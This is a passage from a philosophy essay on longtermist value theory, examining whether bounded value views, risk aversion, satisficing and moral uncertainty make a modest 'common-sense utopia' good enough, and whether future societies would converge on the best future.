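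The same preference can make everyone worse off. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, two agents each choose between a safe and a risky way of doing good, and exactly one of the risky attempts will succeed. Suppose the agents are two distant civilisations, and each can add 1.5 units for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of adding 4. If each puts a ceiling on the value of its own contribution, it values the safe option at 0.53 and the risky one at 0.43. Both therefore play safe and add 3 units in total, although they would certainly have added 4 if both had taken the risk. Greaves and colleagues point out that the members of a group avoid this problem among themselves if they care about the difference they make together, so a ceiling on humanity's joint contribution need not cause it among humans. The problem would still arise between humanity and other civilisations that reason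 in the same way.

Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences are not purely benevolent. They leave open whether other moral considerations might justify these preferences, and discuss the possibility that people want to make a difference because it gives their lives meaning. That might help defend a person who wants to make a difference, but it does less to defend a theory of value. The easygoing reply is supposed to be about how good a future is, and it seems wrong to call Plan A better when Plan B offers the world strictly better odds.

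The forum essay *Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs. One is to match the worst outcome without humanity to the worst outcome under a plan, and the best to the best, instead of comparing outcomes state by state. Without humanity, the universe gets 0 or 10 units. Plan A gives it 10 or 20, so it counts as adding 10 in both cases. Plan B gives it 10 or 21, so it counts as adding 10 or 11 and ranks higher. By the essay's own account, most of its repairs make the comparison between two options depend on whether a third is available. They could also support risky bets on the long-term future even more strongly than ordinary expected value does, which is a problem for anyone who wanted a ceiling in order to avoid such bets.

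### Applying the ceiling before or after subtracting the bads

The futures considered so far contain only good things, but any real future will also contain some suffering. On joint aggregation, we subtract the bads from the goods and apply the curve to the result. On separate aggregation, we apply one curve to the goods and another to the bads, and then subtract.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. With *f* as the curve throughout, the values are:

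| | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Joint aggregation | *f*(9) = 0.99 | *f*(5) = 0.92 |
| Separate aggregation | *f*(10) − *f*(1) = 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60 | *f*(5) = 0.92 |

The larger future is better under joint aggregation, because it has 9 units of net good and the smaller one has 5. The smaller future is better under separate aggregation, because its goods are already close to their ceiling. Going from 5 units of good to 10 adds only 0.08, whereas the first unit of bad subtracts 0.39.

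Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation the more natural method, and show that it makes the target extremely small. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable star systems, and one part in 10²² of what it produces, equivalent to the output of one star system, is bad. That amounts to 5 units of bads, as many as common-sense utopia has of goods. The goods are worth 1 and the bads subtract 0.92, so the civilisation's total value is 0.08. If the worst futures are much worse than the best ones are good, as many people believe, an even smaller share of bads would cancel as much value.

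Common-sense utopia can still be close to ideal on separate aggregation. Suppose that 1 per cent of everything a civilisation produces is bad, whatever its size. Its value is then 0.89 at the size of common-sense utopia and peaks at 0.94 at about two star systems. With further expansion, it falls to 0.08 at a hundred systems and almost to zero for a civilisation that fills a galaxy. If most likely futures are large, few of them are mostly-great, and the view is fussy by that test. But it also suggests that settling for common-sense utopia would not be a catastrophe.

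Joint aggregation has the opposite fault. If a million galaxies are full of good things and a million are full of equally weighty bad things, the two cancel out, and the future is exactly as good as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star raises the balance from 0 to 5 units and the value of the whole from 0 to 0.92. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping", and find it strange that such a small change could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one.

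Almost no likely future is so finely balanced, as the defender can point out, but the problem remains when the balance is less fine. If 51 per cent of what fills the universe is good and 49 per cent is bad, the surplus is astronomically large and joint aggregation gives the future a value of 1. It is hard to believe that almost nothing could be improved in a universe where misery fills almost half of all inhabited worlds. The easygoing liberal wanted to say that common-sense utopia is good enough because its people are free and happy. Joint aggregation does count it as good enough, but by a standard that far worse futures also meet.

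### Whether a ceiling favours extinction

These examples treat goods and bads symmetrically, so value has a floor as well as a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a floor is implausible. On separate aggregation, someone in a world full of suffering and close to the floor could rightly add any amount of further suffering to create a little happiness, since the extra suffering would hardly count. On joint aggregation, the same person should accept a 50–50 gamble between vastly more suffering and enough good to offset the existing suffering.

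Without a floor, however, there is no limit to how bad a future can be, while a good one is never worth more than 1. Suppose we use joint aggregation with *f* for positive balances, and let value fall in a straight line below zero at half a point per unit, the slope of *f* at zero. A dystopia that filled one galaxy of a hundred billion stars, with each star system as bad as common-sense utopia is good, would have a value of −250 billion. If humanity had a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of ending up there and was otherwise certain of a near-best future, the expected value of its future would be about −1.5, which is worse than extinction at 0.

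The linear view does not have this consequence because it gives a good galaxy and an equally bad one the same weight. A minute chance of the bad one is therefore no reason to prefer extinction when great futures are likely. The ceiling removes tiny chances of enormous good from the calculation but leaves in tiny chances of enormous harm, so it should not satisfy someone who adopted it because they objected to gambling everything on remote possibilities.

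One of the defender's answers is that judging extinction to be better does not make it permissible to bring it about, but the defender is still committed to the judgement that extinction would be better.

A better answer is that a society could avoid dystopia without going extinct. If it could lock in common-sense utopia and remove the danger, it would secure a value of 0.92, compared with 0 for extinction. On this view, settling for common-sense utopia could be the best thing that ever happened to humanity. But the lock-in would have to be extraordinarily secure, because even a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of failure could outweigh the benefit.

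The defender can also keep a floor but set it further below zero than the ceiling is above it. If the worst possible future has a value of −10 and survival otherwise leads to a near-best future, survival is better than extinction as long as the chance of the worst future is below about 9 per cent. The objection to floors still applies, but only to worlds that are already terrible. A higher floor makes extinction preferable in fewer cases, but it also means that further suffering stops counting sooner. There may be no comfortable place to put the floor, but −10 seems easier to accept than no floor or one as close to zero as the ceiling.

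### Average welfare and numbers

In August 2025, the commenter OscarD proposed a different kind of ceiling under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm 2025), a summary of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He suggested that the value of a world is its inhabitants' average welfare multiplied by a function of population size. The function grows more and more slowly as the population increases, so adding more equally good lives eventually makes little difference. For worlds with negative welfare, the function grows linearly, because he thinks each addition of suffering makes things worse by as much as the last.

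This avoids scale tipping. If goods and bads exactly balance across two million galaxies, average welfare is zero. One more happy star system hardly changes the average or the size of the population, so the value of the world stays close to zero. The table compares the proposal with the two kinds of aggregation. For simplicity, average welfare runs from −1 to 1, *f* is the function of size, and separate aggregation has a floor.

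| Future | Joint | Separate | Average times size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All reachable stars, one part in 10²² bad | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| All reachable stars, 1% bad | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| All reachable stars, 49% bad | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Balanced galaxies plus one common-sense utopia | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

OscarD's proposal gives the most believable results in every row where the three differ. It allows for a few flaws in a huge civilisation while still taking widespread misery into account.

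Replying in the comments, MacAskill identified the proposal as the simplest kind of variable-value view and attributed it to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Tarsney and Thomas credit Thomas Hurka with introducing such views in 1983, and cite Ng's 1989 discussion of one. MacAskill agreed that the proposal avoids scale tipping, which he called neat, but raised three objections. It has to apply only to the difference humanity makes, because otherwise it is linear in practice. It violates separability, the principle that which option is better should not depend on people the choice does not affect. And it would probably make near-term extinction look very good. OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses and said they were part of why he favours the total view.

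Tarsney and Thomas's proof supports the first objection, because it covers variable-value views as well as average utilitarianism. They also give an example of what can go wrong when separability fails. In it, everyone in the Milky Way cares about average welfare and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send us conclusive evidence that they had done so. The average would then be so close to zero, and so hard to move, that we would have to behave almost like total utilitarians.

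Counting only the people who live from now on would exclude past animals and much of the distant universe, but it creates conflicts between generations. In a case from Tarsney and Thomas, two planners each want the highest average welfare from their own time onwards. The earlier planner can create one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before the later planner acts, or one with a welfare of −1, who will live afterwards. The later planner can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6.

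If the earlier planner creates the neutral life, the later one ignores it and creates the single person at 6, so the average across both periods is 3. If the earlier planner creates the bad life, the later one creates three people at 5 to reduce its effect on the average, which is then 3.5. So the earlier planner chooses the bad life, although both planners would have preferred the neutral life followed by three people at 5.

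Variable-value views face another difficulty that matters more for common-sense utopia. Once the population is large, value depends almost entirely on average welfare, and the table's figures depend on the assumption that people in common-sense utopia are as well off as anyone can be. If beings with different minds could have lives ten times as good, common-sense utopia would be worth less than a tenth of the best future. Since a limit on the value of adding people doesn't limit the value of better lives, the easygoing liberal would also need a limit on how good a single life can be, or a reason to think that happy human lives are already close to the best.

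### How much of the easygoing reply survives

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that bounded views are easygoing only if they put a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes and aggregate goods and bads jointly. Because they are asking how many likely futures are mostly-great, their conclusion understates how much a ceiling can support the view that common-sense utopia is good enough. Someone who aggregates goods and bads separately will think badly of most large civilisations but can still regard a small, gentle one as nearly ideal. For that person *v* is high, and settling for such a civilisation is not an existential catastrophe, whatever *p* is. A ceiling on the universe's total value can also keep *v* high if the curve has the right shape or there is enough doubt about aliens.

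The failure of similar views is not strong evidence against a view. Most ways of filling in the details of any moral theory give bad results, so we should judge a view by its best available version. Here, that version probably has a low ceiling on humanity's contribution and a floor some distance below zero. It combines goods and bads roughly as OscarD does, with a limit on how good one life can be.

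Even this version has to rank Plan A above Plan B or adopt a repair that lets irrelevant options affect the ranking, and I don't expect further adjustments to avoid both problems. They arise from valuing humanity's part in the world separately from the world as a whole. Someone can accept this and say that they care whether the human story goes well, and that the story can be complete without humanity spreading through the universe. That is a reasonable thing to care about, and it makes common-sense utopia good enough. But it is much harder to defend as an impartial measure of how good the universe is, which is what the argument from scale was about.

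## Contentment without a ceiling, and uncertainty between moral views

Many people who don't believe in any ceiling on value would still be content with common-sense utopia. Suppose humanity could choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Most people would presumably choose the guaranteed utopia.

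On the gamble scale, someone who prefers the certainty gives common-sense utopia a *v* above 0.1. To rate it mostly-great, they would also have to turn down a 50 per cent chance of the best future. But even with *v* just above 0.1, settling never destroys 90 per cent of expected value, and it destroys more than half only if *p* is above one in nine. On a linear view, where *v* may be 10⁻²², settling is a catastrophe at almost any *p*. So it matters whether people prefer the certainty because of how they value the two futures or for some other reason.

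### Why people prefer the certainty

The simplest explanation is that they are easygoing, with a *v* of, say, 0.8. The target is then wide, provided that enough of the likely futures resemble common-sense utopia. We can test this explanation by removing the risk. Someone with a *v* of 0.8 should think that a free and perfectly safe move from common-sense utopia to the best future would increase value by only a quarter. People who think such a move would be an immense improvement, but still refuse the gamble, must have another reason for refusing.

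*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) distinguishes the value of an outcome from its "utility", which might be its moral value adjusted for attitudes to risk. Suppose someone who is averse to risk thinks that every flourishing star system is equally valuable, but ranks gambles by the average of *n*^(1/22), where *n* is the number of such systems. Common-sense utopia, with one system, scores 1. The best future, with 10²² systems, scores 10. This person is therefore indifferent between common-sense utopia for certain and a 10 per cent chance of the best future, so *v* is 0.1, although they think the best future contains 10²² times as much good. They aren't extraordinarily cautious, since they would accept a gamble to double the size of civilisation as long as the risk of extinction was below about 3 per cent.

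This cautious person gets the same numbers on the gamble scale as someone who thinks each extra star system adds less good than the one before, because both rank every gamble in the same way. On that scale, the cautious person's target is fairly wide, because a civilisation that flourished in one four-millionth of the reachable star systems would be mostly-great. But by their own count, it would have missed nearly all the good it could have achieved. Their caution is a reason to avoid gambling with extinction, but not to be content once that danger has passed. A society that faces no risk of extinction, and would get an ordinary future even if it missed the best one, loses nothing by keeping its options open. In that case, people who dislike risk have no more reason than anyone else to settle for an ordinary future.

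Some people may care about certainty in itself. To test this, suppose that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of extinction whatever it does, and must choose in advance whether survival would bring common-sense utopia or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future. Overall, humanity is choosing between a 10 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 1 per cent chance of the best future. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require anyone who preferred common-sense utopia in the original choice to prefer it here too, because the new choice only mixes both options with the same chance of extinction. Someone who switches to the gamble on the best future violates these conditions, so no single *v* fits their preferences. This means that their preferences can't be measured in this way, but it doesn't show that the target is wide.

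The preference could also be a mistake about scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to evidence that the amount people will pay for charitable work is often insensitive to how much good it does, though they leave open whether this is irrational. A person who reads "10²² star systems" may just picture a very large civilisation. Considering the star systems one at a time may help. Compared with common-sense utopia for certain, the gamble lowers the chance of a flourishing civilisation around our own star from 100 per cent to 10 per cent, and raises it from zero to 10 per cent around every other star within reach. If people then stop preferring the certainty, they had no settled easygoing view, and the target remains as narrow as before. If they still prefer it, they probably understood the numbers well enough.

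Finally, the gamble scale requires the two prospects to be fully comparable, and they may not be. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a very substantive assumption and say that further work should examine what happens without it. Suppose someone can't say whether common-sense utopia is better or worse than a 10 per cent chance of the best future. If the two were equally good, an 11 per cent chance would clearly be better than common-sense utopia. If the person still can't say which is better, the two are incomparable, at least in that person's judgement.

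We can represent such a person with a range of values instead of a single *v*. They might be sure that common-sense utopia is better than a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best future and worse than a 60 per cent chance, but have no view about how it compares with the chances in between. If *p* is 0.1, settling destroys 99 per cent of expected value at the bottom of this range and 6 per cent at the top. For this person, there is no fact about whether settling is a catastrophe or whether the target is wide or narrow.

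### Tiny chances of vast value

Philosophers have examined a more extreme version of the choice. They call a decision theory "fanatical" if it implies that, for any guaranteed good, a tiny chance of a large enough good is better. Barrett thinks fanaticism is extremely counterintuitive, and that it seems even more so on reflection. In his example, a donor can either save a thousand happy lives for certain or fund research with a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research produces a billion happy lives in expectation, so anyone who maximises expected value has to fund it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

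Barrett then raises the research's chance of success to 90 per cent and finds that funding it is intuitively better. Resistance to tiny chances of vast value therefore doesn't carry over to large chances. But the comparison with common-sense utopia is imperfect. If the research fails, the donor has lost the chance to save a thousand lives, whereas a civilisation that loses its gamble goes extinct. Someone could fund the research at 90 per cent and still refuse to risk common-sense utopia at the same odds.

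Barrett's preferred remedy for fanaticism is to discount tiny probabilities. On one version, "tail discounting", we choose a threshold, such as one in a million, and first compare prospects while ignoring any value so high that the chance of reaching or exceeding it is below the threshold. We do the same for extremely low values. This would change the verdict in some of the most extreme cases, such as when *v* is 10⁻²² and *p* is 10⁻²⁰, where a society that settles would no longer lose anything worth counting. But a 10 per cent chance is far above any plausible threshold, and with the same *v*, a linear view still makes the gamble about 10²¹ times as good as common-sense utopia. So even rejecting fanaticism completely need not widen a person's target.

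Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that a general rule against fanaticism fails. He observes that real decisions rarely involve choosing between a certain outcome and a very unlikely one. For example, people who work to prevent extinction believe they are slightly lowering a middling probability, not giving humanity its only slim chance of survival. Someone who objects to trading a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a vast one should also object to trading it for a tiny *increase* in a chance that was already substantial.

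Extending the 10 per cent case shows the problem with this more general objection. Suppose someone would always rather add one common-sense utopia to whatever happens than move 10 percentage points of probability from extinction to the best future, however good that future is. They start with the best future guaranteed, and accept an additional common-sense utopia in exchange for moving 10 points of probability from the best future to extinction. After ten trades they have no chance of the best future, and have ten flourishing star systems instead of 10²². They preferred every step, but the result is far worse than where they started. With a threshold of one in a million, the same thing happens after a million trades.

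Tarsney proves that the general objection conflicts with three principles: preferences never run in a circle, obviously better prospects are preferable, and any outcome could be better or worse. To avoid the ten trades, the person in the example could say that only the first common-sense utopia is worth so much. But then they have adopted diminishing value, or a cautious attitude that works the same way, and are no longer objecting to gambles as such.

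Tarsney recommends that people who dislike fanaticism allow for incomplete preferences, so that someone may prefer neither the guaranteed good nor the long shot. Barrett defends moderation more directly, arguing that fanatics also face its hardest problems. He admits that tail discounting doesn't cover Tarsney's cases, because if there is already a 1 per cent chance of 10²⁷ lives, adding one in 10¹⁸ to that chance counts in full. He is more attracted to discounting tiny chances of *making* an enormous difference. Neither proposal raises the value of common-sense utopia. Tarsney's makes it reasonable not to rank that utopia below the gamble, and Barrett's applies only when the chance of success, or of making a difference, is tiny.

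### Being satisfied with enough

A satisficer chooses an option that is good enough, even if a better one is available. Satisficing is a rule about choice, so it leaves *v* unchanged. A satisficer can agree that common-sense utopia has a tiny fraction of the value of the best future, and that settling for it is an existential catastrophe in the expected-value sense, but deny that anyone is obliged to prevent the loss. This is a coherent answer to a demand for endless sacrifice, but it is less convincing when the better future requires no sacrifice, because the satisficer must also permit a society to turn down a vast improvement for no reason.

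Satisficing could instead be a claim about value, on which all futures above some threshold are equally good. This makes the target wide, but it amounts to a ceiling on value. It also makes the threshold matter far too much. If the threshold is exactly the value of common-sense utopia and anything below it has no value, then a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a 99 per cent chance of the best future and a 1 per cent chance of a very slightly worse version of common-sense utopia.

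In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse sketches a kind of contentment that depends less on a threshold. The person he describes values roughly what they value today and is insensitive to scale. They would think humanity had reached a great future as long as their own "neck of the woods" was as they wanted it and the rest of the future avoided whatever they find morally repugnant. They don't expect their values to guide most of the universe, and they don't mind. Moorhouse thinks views like this may be harder to defend than they first appear, but he doesn't think they are doomed.

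For this person, common-sense utopia is close to ideal, and the target looks wide. Its width depends on the condition about the rest of the future. If a single repugnant practice anywhere would spoil everything, a large civilisation could easily fail. For example, if it has 100,000 independent regions, each with a 99.99 per cent chance of avoiding anything repugnant, the chance that they all do is only about one in 22,000. For the target to be wide, the person must therefore tolerate some distant wrongs, or the civilisation must be able to enforce a few prohibitions everywhere.

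The view is also partial. Two people in different regions could apply it to the same future and disagree about whether it was great, because only one region went well, so it can't be an impartial measure of how good the future is. But on the anti-realist reading that MacAskill allows, what counts is what someone would prefer after ideal reflection, and some people's preferences might still match this view. For them the target is wide, and they don't need to dispute the measurement.

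### Averaging across moral views

A reasonable person will not be certain which view of value is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally between three utilitarian views. The first is linear and has no limit in either direction. The second has a ceiling and a floor. The third has the same ceiling but no floor, so the worst feasible future is far worse than the best one is good. The two views with a ceiling agree about all futures better than extinction.

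| Future | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The obvious way to combine them is to average them, which gives common-sense utopia a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. The other views then seem to outweigh the fussy one, since common-sense utopia would be mostly-great, and better than an even chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. With a *p* of 0.1, settling for it would reduce expected value by only 8 per cent.

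Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this result comes from an arbitrary choice. The scale gives the best feasible future on each view a value of 1, which means only that it is the best on that view. Averaging the columns assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Multiplying every number in the linear column by ten would not change any judgement that a linear utilitarian makes, but it would lower the combined value of common-sense utopia to (0.001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/(10 + 1 + 1), or about 0.13.

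To combine the views, we need an exchange rate between them. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, has separate chapters on such comparisons and on a voting method based on variance. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss several possible rates. We could assume that the views agree on the gap between the worst future and extinction, or between the worst future and the best, instead of the gap between extinction and the best future.

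All three assumptions are flawed in the same way, because they depend on how big the universe happens to be. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better than it had seemed. If we hold the gap between extinction and the best future fixed, someone who learned this would have to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in any choice about benefits of a known size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd, because discovering that there is far more to gain should not make the linear view irrelevant.

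### Variance and pairwise comparison

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that variance is a more plausible basis for putting the views on a common scale. We choose a fixed prior, meaning a probability distribution over possible outcomes, and work out how much each view's values vary across those outcomes. We then rescale the views so that one standard deviation, a measure of this variation, counts equally on all of them. The main argument for this method is that it gives no view higher stakes in general than any other. The prior must stay the same across decisions, because methods that rescale the views for each set of options can recommend choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

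Suppose the prior gives the best future a 10 per cent chance, common-sense utopia 50 per cent, extinction 39.5 per cent and the worst future 0.5 per cent. The standard deviation is 0.31 on the linear view, 0.42 with a ceiling and a floor, and about 705 with a ceiling and no floor. The gap between extinction and the best future is 3.2 standard deviations on the linear view, 2.4 with both limits, and almost zero with a ceiling and no floor. The gap is largest on the linear view because common-sense utopia and extinction have almost the same value there, so most of the probability is concentrated around one value and the standard deviation is smaller.

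The pairwise method compares the views two at a time. The linear view and the view without a floor both count bad things in direct proportion to their amount, and they agree about every choice that involves only bad things, so it is natural to assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. In the table it is −1 on the linear view and −10,000 on the view without a floor, so we have to multiply the linear column by 10,000. The two views with a ceiling agree about every choice between good futures, so it is natural to assume that the best future is equally good on both. The gap between extinction and the best future is then 10,000 times as large on the linear view as on either view with a ceiling.

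Another natural comparison gives almost the same answer. Suppose all three views agree about how good common-sense utopia is, and disagree only about how much better the future could get. We then have to multiply the linear column by 8,000 to bring its figure for common-sense utopia to 0.8. So the high stakes on the linear view don't depend on any assumption about suffering.

Both the variance and pairwise methods give the linear view more influence over choices between good futures than the simple average does. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore suggest that the fairest ways of handling uncertainty are themselves fussy, though they don't draw a strong conclusion. They also mention the reply that, if people knew nothing about what the world was like, those with a linear view would accept very little influence in our world in exchange for more in worlds where they could create more value than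 is possible here, perhaps an infinite amount.

Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing value between theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds at all credible. This objection doesn't apply to the pairwise method, which does compare value between theories. But its comparisons rest on judgements about what two views have in common, and people can reasonably dispute those judgements.

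### A safe option and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply these methods to a choice between two options:

- The safety-focused option has a 5 per cent chance of eutopia, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction.
- The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

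If we treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, then on the linear view the safe option is worth 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6. With a ceiling and a floor, the safe option is worth 0.77 and the ambitious one is again worth 0.6. With a ceiling but no floor, the safe option is still worth 0.77, but the ambitious one is worth about −999, because it carries a 10 per cent chance of a future worth −10,000.

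The table combines these figures under each method, using the invented prior above for the variance method. In every row, extinction has a combined value of 0 and the best feasible future a combined value of 1. The last column shows the share of expected value that a society would lose by settling for common-sense utopia if it had a *p* of 0.1 and no remaining risk of extinction or dystopia.

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Common-sense utopia (*v*) | Lost by settling |
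|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 0.53 | 8% |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 13% |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 13% |
| One standard deviation | 0.354 | 0.346 | 0.34 | 16% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.00026 | 99.7% |

Measured against the best future, the simple average makes the ambitious option hundreds of times worse than extinction. The pairwise method makes it ten times as good as the safe option. The variance method makes the safe option only slightly better than the ambitious one, and Moorhouse and MacAskill report the same order from their own assumptions.

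The near-tie is sensitive to the prior. If the prior chance of the worst future is 1 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, with extinction correspondingly less likely, the ambitious option leads by 0.41 to 0.35. The options themselves haven't changed, but a higher prior chance of dystopia widens the spread of values on the view without a floor. A dystopia of any given size then covers fewer standard deviations and counts for less.

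### When the exchange rate decides whether settling is a catastrophe

With the confidence divided equally, settling counts as a catastrophe only on the pairwise method. To see how the answer changes, let *k* be the number of times larger the gap between extinction and the best future is on the linear view than on either of the views with a ceiling. The combined value of common-sense utopia is

*v* = (0.0001*k* + 1.6) / (*k* + 2)

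If *p* is 0.1, settling destroys more than half of expected value when *k* is above about 16, and more than 90 per cent when *k* is above about 145. The simple average sets *k* at 1 and the pairwise method sets it at 10,000, although the person's confidence in each view, the facts about the society and its chance of a near-best future are the same.

The variance method can also give either answer, depending on the prior. If the prior gives the best and worst futures a 0.1 per cent chance each, common-sense utopia 50 per cent and extinction the rest, the gap on the linear view grows to about 22 standard deviations. The combined *v* falls to 0.08, and a society that still has a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future loses 53 per cent of its expected value by settling. Making the best futures rarer in the prior gives the linear view more weight and lowers the combined *v* of common-sense utopia.

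On the pairwise method, settling can destroy most expected value even if the linear view is unlikely. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that value has a ceiling and 1 per cent confident in the linear view. Settling then destroys about 3 per cent of expected value on the simple average but 93 per cent on the pairwise method, because the pairwise method multiplies the linear view's small probability by enormous stakes. Discounting tiny probabilities doesn't avoid this result, because 1 per cent is too large to count as tiny.

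Someone could deny that any exchange rate between the views is correct. This would be another form of incomparability, in which *v* could be anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.8 and there would be no fact about whether settling is a catastrophe overall. One could still state what follows on each view. With a *p* of 0.1, a society that settles for common-sense utopia loses about 2 per cent of its expected value if there is a ceiling like the one in the table, and 99.9 per cent if value is linear. These figures, together with the person's confidence in each view, are more informative than a combined *v* of 0.53, which hides a disputed exchange rate.

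## Whether a surviving society would find a small target

A small target isn't necessarily hard to hit, because people may aim at it. A low *v* makes ordinary futures poor, but it is little evidence about *p*, the chance that a surviving society reaches a near-best future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes two ways people could reach such a future by aiming for it. Most people with power might come to see what is best and pursue it, or only some might, and then bargain with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the second route more promising, but they don't claim that the two together make even a mostly-great future likely.

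### What people would have to agree on

The first route requires most people with power to agree on the correct moral view and to care enough to act on it. They must want the best outcome, whatever it turns out to be (philosophers call this promoting the good *de dicto*), and not just care about a particular cause. If the target is narrow, people without this motive would hit it only by coincidence.

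People already agree about a great deal, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that agreement to break down once everyone has plenty of health and wealth. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having different ultimate goals. Rival theories of wellbeing rarely conflict today for the same reason.

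Pressure to conform also produces agreement. In 1890, while the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Besides, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may be closer together now than they would be after much more of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart. But a random walk has no destination, and optimists and pessimists disagree about whether reflection has one. If good arguments pull people towards the truth, more reflection will bring them closer together.

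Many societies have turned against slavery and accepted democracy over the past few centuries, but this may be weaker evidence of such a pull than it looks, because we would probably regard our own values as progress whatever they were. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the causes of these changes may not last. For example, liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. There has also been regress by some standards. A total utilitarian might count the fall in family size as an enormous loss, because the United States would now have over a billion people if American women had gone on having at least four children each.

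Many past reforms happened because the victims organised and protested. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will never exist or digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude. These are the cases a future society would most need to get right.

### Whether reflection would settle the disagreements

Superintelligent AI, which would reason much better than any human, could help future people with moral questions by letting each person run billions of simulated reflections and correct factual mistakes. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* thinks this would remove many apparently deep disagreements. The commenter's example is Catholicism, which in the commenter's view is false and survives only in minds that avoid certain simple true thoughts. On this view, a Catholic and a hedonistic utilitarian would stop disagreeing after enough reflection, although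 their ideal futures now look completely different. The commenter accepts that people will dispute how many moral disagreements are like this one.

A forum commenter offers another optimistic argument. People who want to do what is right, whatever that is, but are uncertain which moral theory is true can treat one another's opinions as evidence. Agreement theorems, which are results in probability theory about people who share information, suggest that their views should converge as they pool what they know.

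Suppose two people start with even odds between hedonism and an objective-list theory. One finds evidence that favours hedonism by four to one, and the other finds evidence that favours the objective-list theory by eight to one. The first is now 80 per cent confident in hedonism, and the second is 11 per cent confident. If they pool their evidence, both will be 33 per cent confident.

As the commenter says, this doesn't work for people with fixed aims. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, exchanging facts won't give them the same goal. The example also depends on both people starting from the same odds. If one had started at nine to one for hedonism and the other at nine to one against, the same pooled evidence would have left them 82 per cent and 5 per cent confident in hedonism. With enough further evidence they would still converge, as scientists often do,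 though perhaps on a mistaken view. But much of the evidence in ethics consists of intuitions, and people may disagree about whether an intuition is evidence at all.

The argument is stronger if moral realism is true, meaning that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, because there would then be something people could discover by reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that people's moral beliefs are more likely to converge if realism is true, but they worry that the truth might seem so alien that few people would want to act on it.

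If moral realism is false, the "correct" view for each person is roughly what she would prefer after ideal reflection. She can therefore expect to care about it, but other people's reflection may lead them elsewhere. To want the same future, even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences is best, and on which physical structures produce it most efficiently. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give to simplicity and how far they were willing to move from their present values. It would be surprising if everyone made the same choices. For someone with a linear view and a fat-tailed distribution of efficiency, small differences could eliminate most of the future's value, though an antirealist with more modest demands would lose much less.

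### The immortal dictator

We can use a case from *Beyond Existential Risk* to test whether knowing what is good has to motivate someone to pursue it. In it, an immortal dictator holds all power and has excellent advice. If he might still fail to create a near-best future, then having the means to discover and achieve one is not enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought a global dictator would have a good chance of succeeding.

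Externalists about moral judgement think that a person can sincerely believe something is wrong without becoming any less inclined to do it. If they are right, the dictator could learn exactly which future is best and still prefer to fill the galaxies with monuments to himself. Internalists think that moral belief always brings some motivation, but this motivation might be too weak to outweigh his other desires. He could also, as *Beyond Existential Risk* points out, choose never to learn the truth so that he keeps his current preferences. People may do something similar when they avoid learning how much they ought to give to charity.

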